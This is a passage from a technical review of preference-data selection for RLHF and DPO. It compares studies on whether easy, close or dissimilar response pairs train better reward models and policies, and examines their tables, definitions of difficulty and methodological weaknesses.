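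### Active selection and random pairs in online DPO

The tests above measure how well a reward model learns. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether active selection produces a better policy. The study used online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new responses during training, a judge labels pairs of them, and the policy trains on the labels. It compared random pairs with active selection for four policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, giving both methods the same number of labels. The judges were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5.

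Random selection won every comparison when GPT-5 models were the judges. The table shows how often the judge preferred the policy's response after DPO to its response before DPO.

| Task | Judge | Policy | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |
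| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

The results with reward models as judges were mixed and are harder to trust. One policy's responses got shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate according to the reward model rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured how each policy's accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks.

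On this measure, active selection sometimes prevented large drops in accuracy. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness with the two weaker reward models, random pairs lowered its accuracy by 9.6 and 12.4 points on average, while active selection left it nearly unchanged. But when Llama-3.2-3B trained on general instructions with one of those reward models, active selection lowered accuracy by 9.4 points and random pairs raised it by 1.1. Each average covers three runs, and the runs varied so much that a single collapsed policy could explain most of these differences. With GPT-5-mini as the judge for harmlessness, all three policies gained slightly more accuracy under active selection but had lower win rates.

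The tested method first picks the prompts for which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. The second step favors pairs whose labels the policy can already predict, not close pairs. The first step doesn't make up for this, because varied responses aren't a sign of uncertainty about people's preferences. A request for a poem can have thousands of different answers even if the policy has learned exactly what kind of poem people like. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this method, but it doesn't test information gain, D-optimal selection or any other rule that selects pairs whose labels the model can't predict.

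The other objection was that active selection is slow. One cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds with active selection and 8.95 seconds with random pairs, about 20 times as long. This extra time is hard to justify when an automated judge supplies the labels, but easier to justify when people do. If a cycle used 64 pairs and a person needed a minute for each, labeling would take more than an hour, and better selection would make up for the three extra minutes of computing if it saved even 5% of the labels.

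*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of uncertainty to choose which responses to compare, and introduces two rules that favor pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. It reports that models trained on the resulting datasets did as well as or better than models trained on data from fixed selection methods, with as little as one-sixth of the labels. This appears to contradict Oh and colleagues, whose method also looked for large differences. One difference is that *ActiveUltraFeedback* estimates how uncertain the predicted quality of each response is. A pair can have a large predicted gap that is still uncertain, and the model then learns more from its label than from the label of a pair whose gap is well established.

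## Experiments that train reward models on easy, close and mixed pairs

If easy pairs add little, as premise 2 states, a reward model trained on them should do worse than one trained on the same number of closer pairs. Researchers who ran this comparison more often found the opposite. Their results are hard to compare because the experiments defined "easy" differently, by how raters voted, how far apart some reward model scored the responses, or how different the two texts looked. The results also depend on the test pairs, since training on easy pairs is an advantage if the test pairs are also easy.

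### Summaries sorted by how well raters agreed

Gooding and Mansoor had warned about superficial learning opportunities, and they tested that warning on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They kept only comparisons with votes from more than one rater and drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One set had the highest agreement and another the lowest, and for both they favored comparisons with many votes. A representative set matched the distribution of agreement rates in the original data, and the last set was random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter T5 model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly sampled comparisons, which included both easy and close pairs.

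The representative set produced the most accurate reward model and the fastest improvement, while the lowest-agreement set did clearly worse than all the others. Training on easy pairs therefore worked better than training on evenly split ones, and a mixture worked better than either. This supports using varied pairs more than it supports premise 2.

Choosing the lowest-agreement set from comparisons with many votes favored the most evenly split pairs, such as the two road trip summaries with their 11 to 11 vote. The set's poor result is good evidence against training only on evenly split pairs, but much weaker evidence against using pairs on which raters split 65 to 35. Those pairs have a real majority and nearly as much Fisher information as evenly split ones.

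A project can also keep its close pairs and use agreement as a sign of how strong each preference is. *ResponseRank* did this and matched the final benchmark performance of ordinary Bradley-Terry training with about 30% fewer pairs.

Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings from SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries. The experts rated coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. In the table, 1 means the reward model and the experts ranked the summaries in the same order, and −1 means they ranked them in opposite orders. The last row shows ROUGE-1, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a human-written one.

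| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Representative | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| None (ROUGE-1) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The highest-agreement model did far better than the representative one on consistency (a correlation of 0.75 against 0.35) but worse on coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that models learn different aspects of quality from pairs with different levels of agreement. The results for the random set make this doubtful. The authors note that this set had much the same spread of agreement as the representative one, because few comparisons had repeated votes. Yet the models trained on those two sets differ by 0.34 on consistency, almost as much as the 0.40 between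 the highest-agreement and representative models. Something other than agreement, perhaps which 2,000 comparisons were in each set, can evidently change these correlations a great deal.

Two patterns are harder to attribute to chance. The lowest-agreement model comes last in every column, and the highest-agreement model beats ROUGE-1 in every column. The highest-agreement model therefore learned a fair amount about summary quality from 2,000 easy pairs, in this case for summaries of news articles instead of Reddit posts.

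In the last test, Gooding and Mansoor used each reward model to train a policy, a small T5 summarizer, and scored its summaries with three versions of ROUGE. The representative set gave the highest scores before overfitting began, and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst. With the highest-agreement set, ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) and ROUGE-L (the longest shared sequence) didn't rise, even though the reward model had been accurate on test pairs.

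That result is the study's best support for the worry about superficial learning, but ROUGE is a weak measure of summary quality. In the SummEval comparison, ROUGE-L correlated at only 0.07 with expert ratings of coherence and 0.24 with relevance, so a summarizer could improve without scoring higher on it. The study also covers only one task. It recommends generating and labeling the easy comparisons automatically and saving human raters for the difficult ones.

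### Pairs with a known reward gap

When researchers sort pairs by votes, a bad result on close pairs could mean that those pairs teach little or that their labels are unreliable. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by treating a strong reward model's scores as the true reward, which gives them the true margin of every pair.

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues measured difficulty with such an oracle. They trained reward models, and they trained policies with DPO and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how their rewards compare. Pairs with larger gaps gave consistently better results, particularly with smaller base models, and the advantage persisted when reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched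 or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute.

This is the most direct evidence against premise 2, because the study was designed to isolate difficulty. However, the abstract doesn't identify the test pairs, and if those also had large gaps, the test would have favored training on easy pairs. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that hard examples work best for GRPO, but its hard examples are problems the base model usually fails, not pairs with a small reward gap, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the GRPO result here.

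Pukdee and colleagues recommended pairing the best of many responses with a weaker one when labels are scarce. In their main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote N responses to each prompt from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with varied instructions, and a published reward model identified the best one. With the wider gaps that come from N = 16, a reward model trained on 2,048 pairs was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Unreliable labels can't explain the results, because the published reward model's choice of the best response determined the label, which made labels as correct for close pairs as for easy ones. Pairing the best response with the worst, which widens the gap further, beat pairing it with a random one when there were few pairs and made little difference when there were many.

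The saving could disappear with human raters. Pukdee and colleagues say that finding the best of N responses takes log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. With 16 responses, the tournament has four rounds and takes 15 comparisons. The 2,048 wide pairs would therefore require 30,720 judgments, almost four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary pairs. The method saves human effort only where people can pick the best of 16 much faster than they could make 15 comparisons, as they may be able to with images.

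### When wide gaps leave too much out

In a second experiment with artificial data, wide gaps stopped helping once labels were plentiful. From 8,192 pairs upward, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. With UltraFeedback, a large N never did worse than a small one.

A likely reason is the difference in test pairs. In the artificial data, they came evenly from all possible responses, including middling ones. The UltraFeedback test pairs did not. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) describes the dataset as pairing the highest-scoring response to a prompt with the lowest. If that is right, most of the UltraFeedback test pairs had wide gaps, and never having compared two middling responses would hardly lower a reward model's score on them.

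Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give this kind of omission a measure, which they call connectivity. Take any two reward models that training could produce and compare the margins they assign. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

(average squared difference in margin on training pairs) / (average squared difference in margin on test pairs).

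The general definition uses a variance in place of the lower average, but the idea is the same. When connectivity is low, two reward models can assign nearly identical margins to the training pairs and still disagree about the test pairs, so the labels don't determine which model is right. Connectivity falls as N grows, because comparisons among middling responses become scarce.

Pairs can also be too hard for good coverage. In artificial data, Pukdee and colleagues favored either low-scoring rejected responses, which make easy pairs, or high-scoring ones, which make hard pairs. Connectivity dropped at both extremes, and accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. Accuracy could also be poor when connectivity was high, because small margins could still spoil the ranking. Widening the smallest margins without changing the order of the responses raised accuracy substantially, mostly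 when there were few pairs.

They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all the models on UltraFeedback. The trained models assigned the margins in the table.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
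| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins, yet it beat both strongly safety-focused datasets by about four points, so ranking these three by margin would have put the best one last. SHP apparently did better because its comparisons cover more of what UltraFeedback tests. These results can't prove that explanation, because the four datasets differ in many ways, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data.

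The responses a reward model should be trained on depend on its purpose. According to the theory in the Best-of-N paper, the margin a model learns between two responses grows with the share of sampled responses whose quality lies between them. A safety model, which has to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, should therefore be trained on many mediocre answers. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of responses in PKU-SafeRLHF. Sampling more low-scoring responses raised accuracy, while sampling more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. Extra high-scoring responses also hurt on school math problems. Both changes alter which pairs are easy, but their effect depended on whether the new pairs were relevant to the distinction being tested.

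### Keeping pairs with large model margins

Most projects have no oracle and must estimate difficulty with their own reward model. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an initial model on Anthropic's conversations, then ranked the training pairs by the size of its margin. They kept the pairs with the largest margins, varying the share from 40% to 90%, and trained a new reward model on each selection. The selected pairs are mostly predictable, but they include some that the model confidently ranks in the wrong order, because the method ignores the sign of the margin.

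To see whether these pairs were also easy, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest margins, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on more than half, and its overall choice matched the human label on 83%. Among the fifth with the smallest margins, it gave the same answer every time on fewer than 40%, and its overall choice matched the human label on less than half. Filtering by margin therefore selected somewhat easier pairs and also removed many labels that looked no better than random.

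The theory behind the method concerns only the second of these effects. Lin and colleagues compare the loss computed from one label per pair with the loss computed from the raters' full choice probability, and show that the two are closer when p is high and similar across pairs. This is expected, because a single label represents a nearly unanimous vote more accurately than a split one. But this standard measures the noise in the labels rather than how much a model can learn from them, since a thousand copies of one easy comparison would score very well on it.

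The reward models were about equally accurate on 1,000 randomly chosen test pairs, whether they were trained on all the data, a random subset or the pairs with the largest margins. But "calibrated accuracy," the average probability the model gave to the rater's choice, rose. Lin and colleagues take this to confirm that pairs with small differences impair a reward model, but inflated scores would have the same effect. A model that ranks 70% of test pairs correctly, always at a margin of 1, has a calibrated accuracy of 59%. Tripling all its scores raises the figure to 68% without changing any ranking. A higher value isn't necessarily better, because if raters choose one response in a pair with probability p, a model that predicted p exactly would average p² + (1 − p)² on that pair, which is the expected agreement between two raters.

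The policies improved. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's response to the one human raters had chosen in the test data. For each of the two kinds of subset, it gives the best result among the sizes tried.

| Policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-margin subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
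| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

Picking the best of several subset sizes inflates the results for both random and large-margin subsets, which is probably why a random subset of about half the data appears to beat the full dataset for Mistral. The large-margin pairs still beat the best random subset by 6 to 9 points. Better ranking is an unlikely explanation, because the reward models ranked test pairs about equally well. Larger score differences weaken the effect of the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point, so unless the training rescaled the rewards, some of the gain may have come from letting the policy move further from that point.

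Results got worse again when the filter became too strict, somewhere between keeping 60% and 40% of the data. Lin and colleagues believe the remaining pairs were so uniform that the reward model learned an oversimplified preference. Gooding and Mansoor had warned of a similar problem. Reward models trained instead on the pairs with the smallest margins did worse than guessing, with accuracy below 50%.

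The same filter, computed from DPO's implicit rewards, raised DPO's win rate to 73.6%, from 66.8% with all pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) likewise found that difficult pairs often harm DPO, but that they help when the policy only learns to imitate the preferred response.

### Keeping pairs the selector gets wrong

Qi and colleagues recommended the opposite. They used a version of Llama 3 already trained on preferences to compute the gap between DPO's implicit rewards for the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They then trained reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on this selection and on those made by other methods. The table gives the models' overall scores on RewardBench. One of the other methods, SDPO, comes from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), a DPO study that favors filtering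 out overly difficult examples. In this comparison, SDPO picked pairs with large margins that a reward model was confident about.

| Dataset | Smallest gaps (10%) | SDPO (10%) | Random (10%) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

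On all four datasets, reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher overall than those trained on random pairs. They also scored higher on a fifth dataset of human preferences. They outscored models trained on the full data overall only on SHP. Qi and colleagues report surpassing the full data in more than 67.5% of cases, but their reward models did so in 11 of 20 comparisons, counting four categories and a total for each dataset. Training on the full data gave the best reasoning scores on all four datasets. On Skywork, the reasoning score was 83.5% with the full data, 61.4% with the smallest gaps and 63.4% with random pairs.

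These results are not clear support for close pairs, because the method selects pairs with the smallest signed gap. It therefore starts with the most negative gaps, where the selector scores the losing response higher. If the selector disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, every selected pair has a negative gap. That is plausible, given how often Wang and colleagues' reward models disagreed even with labels they had trained on.

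The paper's justification doesn't fit this choice. Qi and colleagues exclude negative gaps as undesirable, and so argue that the training update is largest when the gap is zero. But the update keeps growing as the gap becomes more negative, so their method favors pairs whose labels contradict the selector. People may find these pairs easy or close. Some will correct a real mistake in the selector's preferences, and others will be mislabeled.

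The results for different selection sizes suggest that wrong labels are concentrated at the extreme. On SHP, keeping 5% of the pairs gave a score of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for 10% and a peak of 71.1% for 15%. Too little data is unlikely to explain the low score at 5%, since that selection has about 19,000 pairs, roughly three times as many as the UltraFeedback selection that scored 73.3%.

SDPO is the closest the study comes to testing easy pairs, although it also filters by uncertainty. It too beat random selection on all four datasets, so the experiment shows only that this way of choosing easy pairs did worse than choosing contradicted pairs, not that easy pairs are worse than average. On RLHFlow the difference was less than a tenth of a point. RewardBench consists of pairs with a settled better answer, which makes them fairly easy for a careful rater, though its Chat-Hard category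 is difficult for models.

### Dissimilar responses and the size of the model

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen and colleagues, 2024) called a pair "high information" if its two responses were dissimilar, on the grounds that a reward model needs some contrast to learn from. This is almost the reverse of what "information" usually means in arguments against high-agreement pairs. Shen and colleagues converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and counted a pair as dissimilar if the cosine similarity of the two lists was below 0.8.

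Text similarity doesn't directly measure how people would vote. A working program and its copy with one fatal bug are an easy pair with nearly identical text, and two very different poems may split raters evenly. Similarity is closer to the feature difference in the Fisher information formula than to the true margin. Similarity and margin are probably related in practice, since raters tend to agree more when responses are more distinct. A set of dissimilar pairs is therefore likely to be somewhat easier than a random one.

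Shen and colleagues trained some reward models on dissimilar pairs from four public datasets and others on random samples of the same size, then tested them on each dataset's evaluation pairs, which were not selected for similarity. Training on dissimilar pairs often gave better accuracy with a model of 350 million parameters, but made little difference with models of 1 billion or more.

They also reversed 30% of the labels in each dataset to see how much errors matter. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and the paper describes the datasets as extremely tolerant of noise. But guessing gets half the pairs right, so a model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its peak but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. Clean labels therefore matter more than they appear to when accuracy is compared only with its peak, which strengthens the case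 for methods that select easy pairs.

Dissimilar pairs worked better for the smallest model, and Wibisono and colleagues later found a similar pattern with reward gaps, where easy pairs helped smaller base models most. A larger model may already represent good and bad responses differently enough to learn from subtle comparisons, while a small one may still need obvious ones.

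## Experiments that train policies on easy and close pairs, and why results conflict

Developers want a better reward model only because it should lead to a better policy, and several studies test the policy directly. Most train policies with DPO on pairs of varying difficulty, and most find that easy pairs work better. The studies disagree about how wide the gap between the two responses should be and what to do with close pairs.

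Their main test is AlpacaEval 2, in which a policy answers 805 questions and a language model compares its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Such judges tend to favor long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. Win rates below are length-controlled unless stated otherwise.

### Removing the pairs that trained policies get wrong

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* measured a pair's difficulty by the average loss of three policies that hadn't trained on it. The researchers split a dataset at random, trained a policy with DPO on one half and calculated its loss on each pair in the other half. They then swapped the halves, and repeated the process with two more random splits. The pairs with the highest loss are the ones the policies confidently rank against the label. This method measures how well trained policies predict a pair's label, which isn't the same as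 how strongly raters agree on it.

The ranking was stable. For 300 test pairs, the researchers also recorded the training step after which a policy reliably favored the chosen response. Policies learned the pairs in a similar order across four models and ten training subsets, and this order correlated with the ranking by loss at 0.92 to 0.93.

They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Argilla, a smaller and cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs. In all eight combinations, training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs beat training on all of them. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them from easy to hard, so the gain came from leaving out the hard ones. On UltraFeedback, the method raised the win rate of a Mistral model from 15.1% to 27.1% and that of a Llama model from 18.2% to 24.9%.

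These results complicate selecting pairs by the size of the training update. A pair that the policy ranks the wrong way round gets a push above 0.5, so the harmful pairs also had some of the largest updates.

### Close pairs under DPO and under imitation

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* used a measure that is easier to obtain, the gap between the ratings that language models had already given the two responses in UltraFeedback. The researchers divided the dataset into three parts by the size of this gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each part and trained Llama-3-8B separately on each sample with DPO. Performance declined steadily as the gap narrowed.

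Close pairs were more useful with a supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains the policy to imitate a response and doesn't use the rejected ones. The researchers' method, MixDPO, first trains the policy with DPO on pairs with wider gaps, then fine-tunes it on the chosen responses from the closest pairs. The table shows how the results depended on the number of pairs used for fine-tuning.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Pairs used for imitation | Win rate | Win rate without length control |
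|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 0 | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, gap below 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, gap below 1 | about 18,700 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, gap below 1.5 | about 30,700 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

Imitation helped only in a small dose. Even then, MixDPO scored 16.6% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, where ordinary DPO scored 20.4%.

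A robustness check gives better evidence that the loss matters. The researchers swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next-closest tenth, so the policy trained with DPO on the closest pairs and imitated responses from the next-closest. The win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. The closest pairs seem to hurt the policy under DPO in a way they don't under imitation, although the swap also changed which responses the policy imitated.

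### How DPO can make both responses less likely

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* attributes the harm to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. For example, if training lowers the log-probability of the rejected response by 5 and that of the chosen response by 2, the margin grows by 3 times DPO's constant and the loss falls, but the policy is only 14% as likely as before to write the chosen response. Since probabilities add up to 1, the lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than either.

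An update that makes the rejected response less likely can also make the chosen response less likely, and this risk is greater when the two share much of their wording. Training the model to imitate the chosen response avoids the problem by raising that response's probability directly.

A reward model's scores have no fixed total, and lowering them all equally changes none of its predictions. Training on a close pair could still lower both responses' scores relative to those of other responses, but the other scores don't have to rise as a result. A pair that harms a policy under DPO may therefore be harmless or useful for training a reward model. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* similarly warns that its principle may not carry over to RLHF with a separate reward model.

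Displacement is unlikely to be the only reason easy pairs do well. Wibisono and colleagues found the same advantage in reward models, which aren't subject to displacement. The MixDPO paper also tested three modified losses meant to prevent displacement, which gave win rates between 4.3% and 4.6%, about half that of ordinary DPO. Filtering out the pairs most prone to displacement gave 8.1% at best. Poor tuning could explain some of these results, but if displacement were the main problem, at least one of the remedies should have helped.

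In UltraFeedback, pairs with small rating gaps tended to have responses that differed more in meaning, as measured by an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers. The researchers suspect that this model represents the responses poorly.

### Why the widest gap isn't the best

A common way to build DPO data is to pair the best of several sampled responses with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether this is the right choice. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a public reward model called ArmoRM and kept seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses form 21 kinds of pair, and they trained one policy on each kind from each of four starting models, for a total of 84 policies.

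The table shows a follow-up with 400 responses per prompt and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a win rate of 23.8% before training.

| Rejected response | Win rate, best response chosen | Win rate, chosen response two deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Two deviations above the mean | 28.4% | – |
| One deviation above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One deviation below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
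| Two deviations below | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| The worst | 42.0% | 39.4% |

Training on pairs with a narrow gap between the chosen and rejected responses gave weak results, although even the narrowest gap was better than no training. Widening the gap helped until the rejected response was about average. Widening it further made little difference, except that using the very worst response lowered the win rate by 7 to 11 points.

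Xiao and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, because pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked but not the best policy. They support this with a derivation in which the gap between best and worst grows with the number of samples until the loss provides almost no training signal. But that gap is between ArmoRM's scores, while the DPO loss depends on the policy's own margin, which starts at zero for every pair. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 400 responses is often broken in some obvious way, so the policy could learn to tell the two apart from surface features. Wang and colleagues suspected the same of reward models trained on the pairs with the widest margins.

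Xiao and colleagues recommend using the worst of five responses as the rejected one and the best of many as the chosen one. With this rule, policies mostly kept improving as the number of responses rose from 5 to 200. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, it is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below, but the table suggests that this difference hardly matters.

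### Wide gaps that the policy has not yet learned

Some researchers recommend pairs whose responses an external reward model scores far apart, while others recommend pairs whose DPO implicit rewards are close together. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that the two rules often give opposite verdicts on the same pair. The rules are compatible, because the first estimates the true margin and the second uses the policy's current model margin. Huang and colleagues combine them in a measure they call alignment potential:

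alignment potential = |external reward margin| − |policy's implicit margin|.

A pair with an external margin of 5 scores 4.5 if the policy's margin is 0.5, but only 0.5 if the policy's margin is already 4.5. A pair scores 0 if both margins are 0.5. The measure therefore favors easy pairs on which the policy's margin is still small, which premise 2 does not account for.

The absolute values protect against errors by the reward model. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and be among the first selected. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed with more of the labels on pairs selected with absolute values. But the measure also gives low scores to pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong and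 the label is right, which would be among the most valuable.

Huang and colleagues trained two policies on the 40% of pairs with the highest potential, about 24,000. The policies' win rates were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, and 4.7 and 7.1 points higher on Arena-Hard, than with a random 40%. Selecting by either margin alone also beat random selection, but by less. DPO's implicit rewards are all zero before training, so the team substituted the average log-probability per word fragment from a related method, SimPO. They also had to tune the weight given to the policy's margin.

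Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts instead of pairs. They sample five responses to a prompt, use a reward model to estimate the probability p that one response is preferred to the other in each pair, and calculate the variance of p, called the preference variance. The average of p is 0.5 by symmetry, so this variance is the average of (p − 0.5)², which ranges from 0 to 0.25.

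Expected agreement on a pair, p² + (1 − p)², equals 0.5 + 2(p − 0.5)², so average agreement over a prompt's pairs is 0.5 plus twice the preference variance. If the reward model's probabilities match those of raters, selecting prompts with high preference variance selects those on which raters would agree most.

Those prompts trained slightly better policies. Across two models and two datasets, training on the half with the highest variance beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points. In another test, training on 10% of UltraFeedback's prompts gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the whole dataset. Guo and colleagues describe the labels in that test as human, but *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports that language models produced UltraFeedback's ratings, so the result is weak evidence about human disagreement.

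The theory behind the method is less convincing. Guo and colleagues derive an upper limit on the size of a prompt's DPO update, and this limit shrinks to zero as the variance of the policy's predicted preferences does. But before training, every implicit reward is zero, so this variance is also zero, yet the labels still produce an update. The limit therefore can't hold as stated at the first step.

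### Different measures select different pairs

Studies conflict partly because they define "difficult" differently. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* divided its pairs into easy, medium and difficult by loss, then compared the groups' margins as scored by ArmoRM and GPT-4. The margins overlapped so much that they could not reliably predict a pair's difficulty. Removing pairs with small reward margins will therefore leave in many that filtering by loss would remove.

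The choice of measure can also determine whether a method appears to work. MixDPO's win rate dropped from 14.4% with rating gaps to 7.1% with reward-model margins, below that of ordinary DPO. With embedding distance, MixDPO's win rate was 8.8%. Both alternatives used a learning rate one-tenth as high, though, which may account for part of the drop.

Differences in definition don't explain every conflicting result. Qi and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest signed DPO gaps, which are roughly the ones that *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* discards. Both papers reported improvements, but Qi and colleagues trained reward models, while the other paper trained policies.

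### Wrong labels among the close pairs

If close pairs have more wrong labels, removing them makes the remaining labels more accurate as well as making the data easier. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *REAL*, argue this for pairs of similar responses, which they expect people to mislabel more often. They chose pairs for labeling by how far apart the responses' embeddings were, and report that pairs of dissimilar responses agreed better with human preferences and worked better for DPO training, saving up to 65% of annotators' work.

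*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* disputes that label errors are the main problem. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't prevent the drop in performance. But this test could detect mislabeling only if it affected most of those pairs. If a third were mislabeled, reversing every label would leave two-thirds mislabeled. The researchers consider two of the three hardest examples they print to be mislabeled.

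Stronger evidence comes from reversing only the labels that ArmoRM disputed, which raised win rates by less than a point, whereas removing the hardest half of the pairs raised them by 7 to 12 points. This suggests that wrong labels explain only part of the harm from hard pairs, although the test would miss errors that ArmoRM shares. The harm was greater on UltraFeedback, which has known labeling errors, than on the cleaner Argilla data, as expected if errors contribute to it.

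### Better chosen responses

The winner of an easy pair is often a better response than the winner of a close one. Since DPO trains the policy to favor chosen responses, easy pairs could have an advantage even if the gap between the two responses doesn't matter. Xiao and colleagues held the rejected response at two standard deviations below the mean and found that policies improved as the chosen response got better. Improving the chosen response also widens the gap, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

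Their follow-up table can be used to roughly separate the effect of the gap from that of the chosen response's quality. The best of 400 normally distributed scores is on average about three standard deviations above the mean, so each figure in the first column has about the same gap as the figure one row lower in the second. The policy trained with the better chosen response had a lower win rate at a gap of one standard deviation (28.4% against 35.2%) and no higher a win rate at gaps of two to four. Its win rate was clearly higher at a gap of five (49.1% against 39.4%), but there the other policy trained on the very worst responses, which lowered the win rate in both columns. Widening the gap while holding the chosen response fixed, by contrast, raised the win rate by 20 points. The gap itself evidently matters, at least when both chosen responses are already very good.

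Another small test, in the MixDPO paper, supports the same conclusion. It compared training on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same high rating with training on 2,000 in which both had the same low rating. The high-rated pairs gave a higher win rate with Mistral (4.2% against 3.3%) but a slightly lower one with Llama (2.7% against 2.9%).

### Larger models and larger datasets

A pair that is too hard for a small model may be useful to a larger one. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* trained Qwen models of three sizes on Argilla, adding pairs from easiest to hardest. Performance peaked with the easiest 64% of pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from curves fitted to ten runs per size, but they rise with model size, as expected. The 7-billion-parameter model also benefited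 less from a difficulty ranking made by the 3-billion-parameter model than from its own. Filtering data with a small model may therefore remove pairs that a larger final model could learn from.

The amount of data should matter as well. *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyzed which examples to keep when discarding part of a dataset. The analysis used a perceptron, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes by which side of a boundary they fall on. When data is scarce, it is best to keep easy examples, far from the boundary, because they show roughly where the boundary lies. Abundant data already establishes the rough location, so examples near the boundary become more useful because they determine its exact position. Experiments with image classifiers showed the same reversal.

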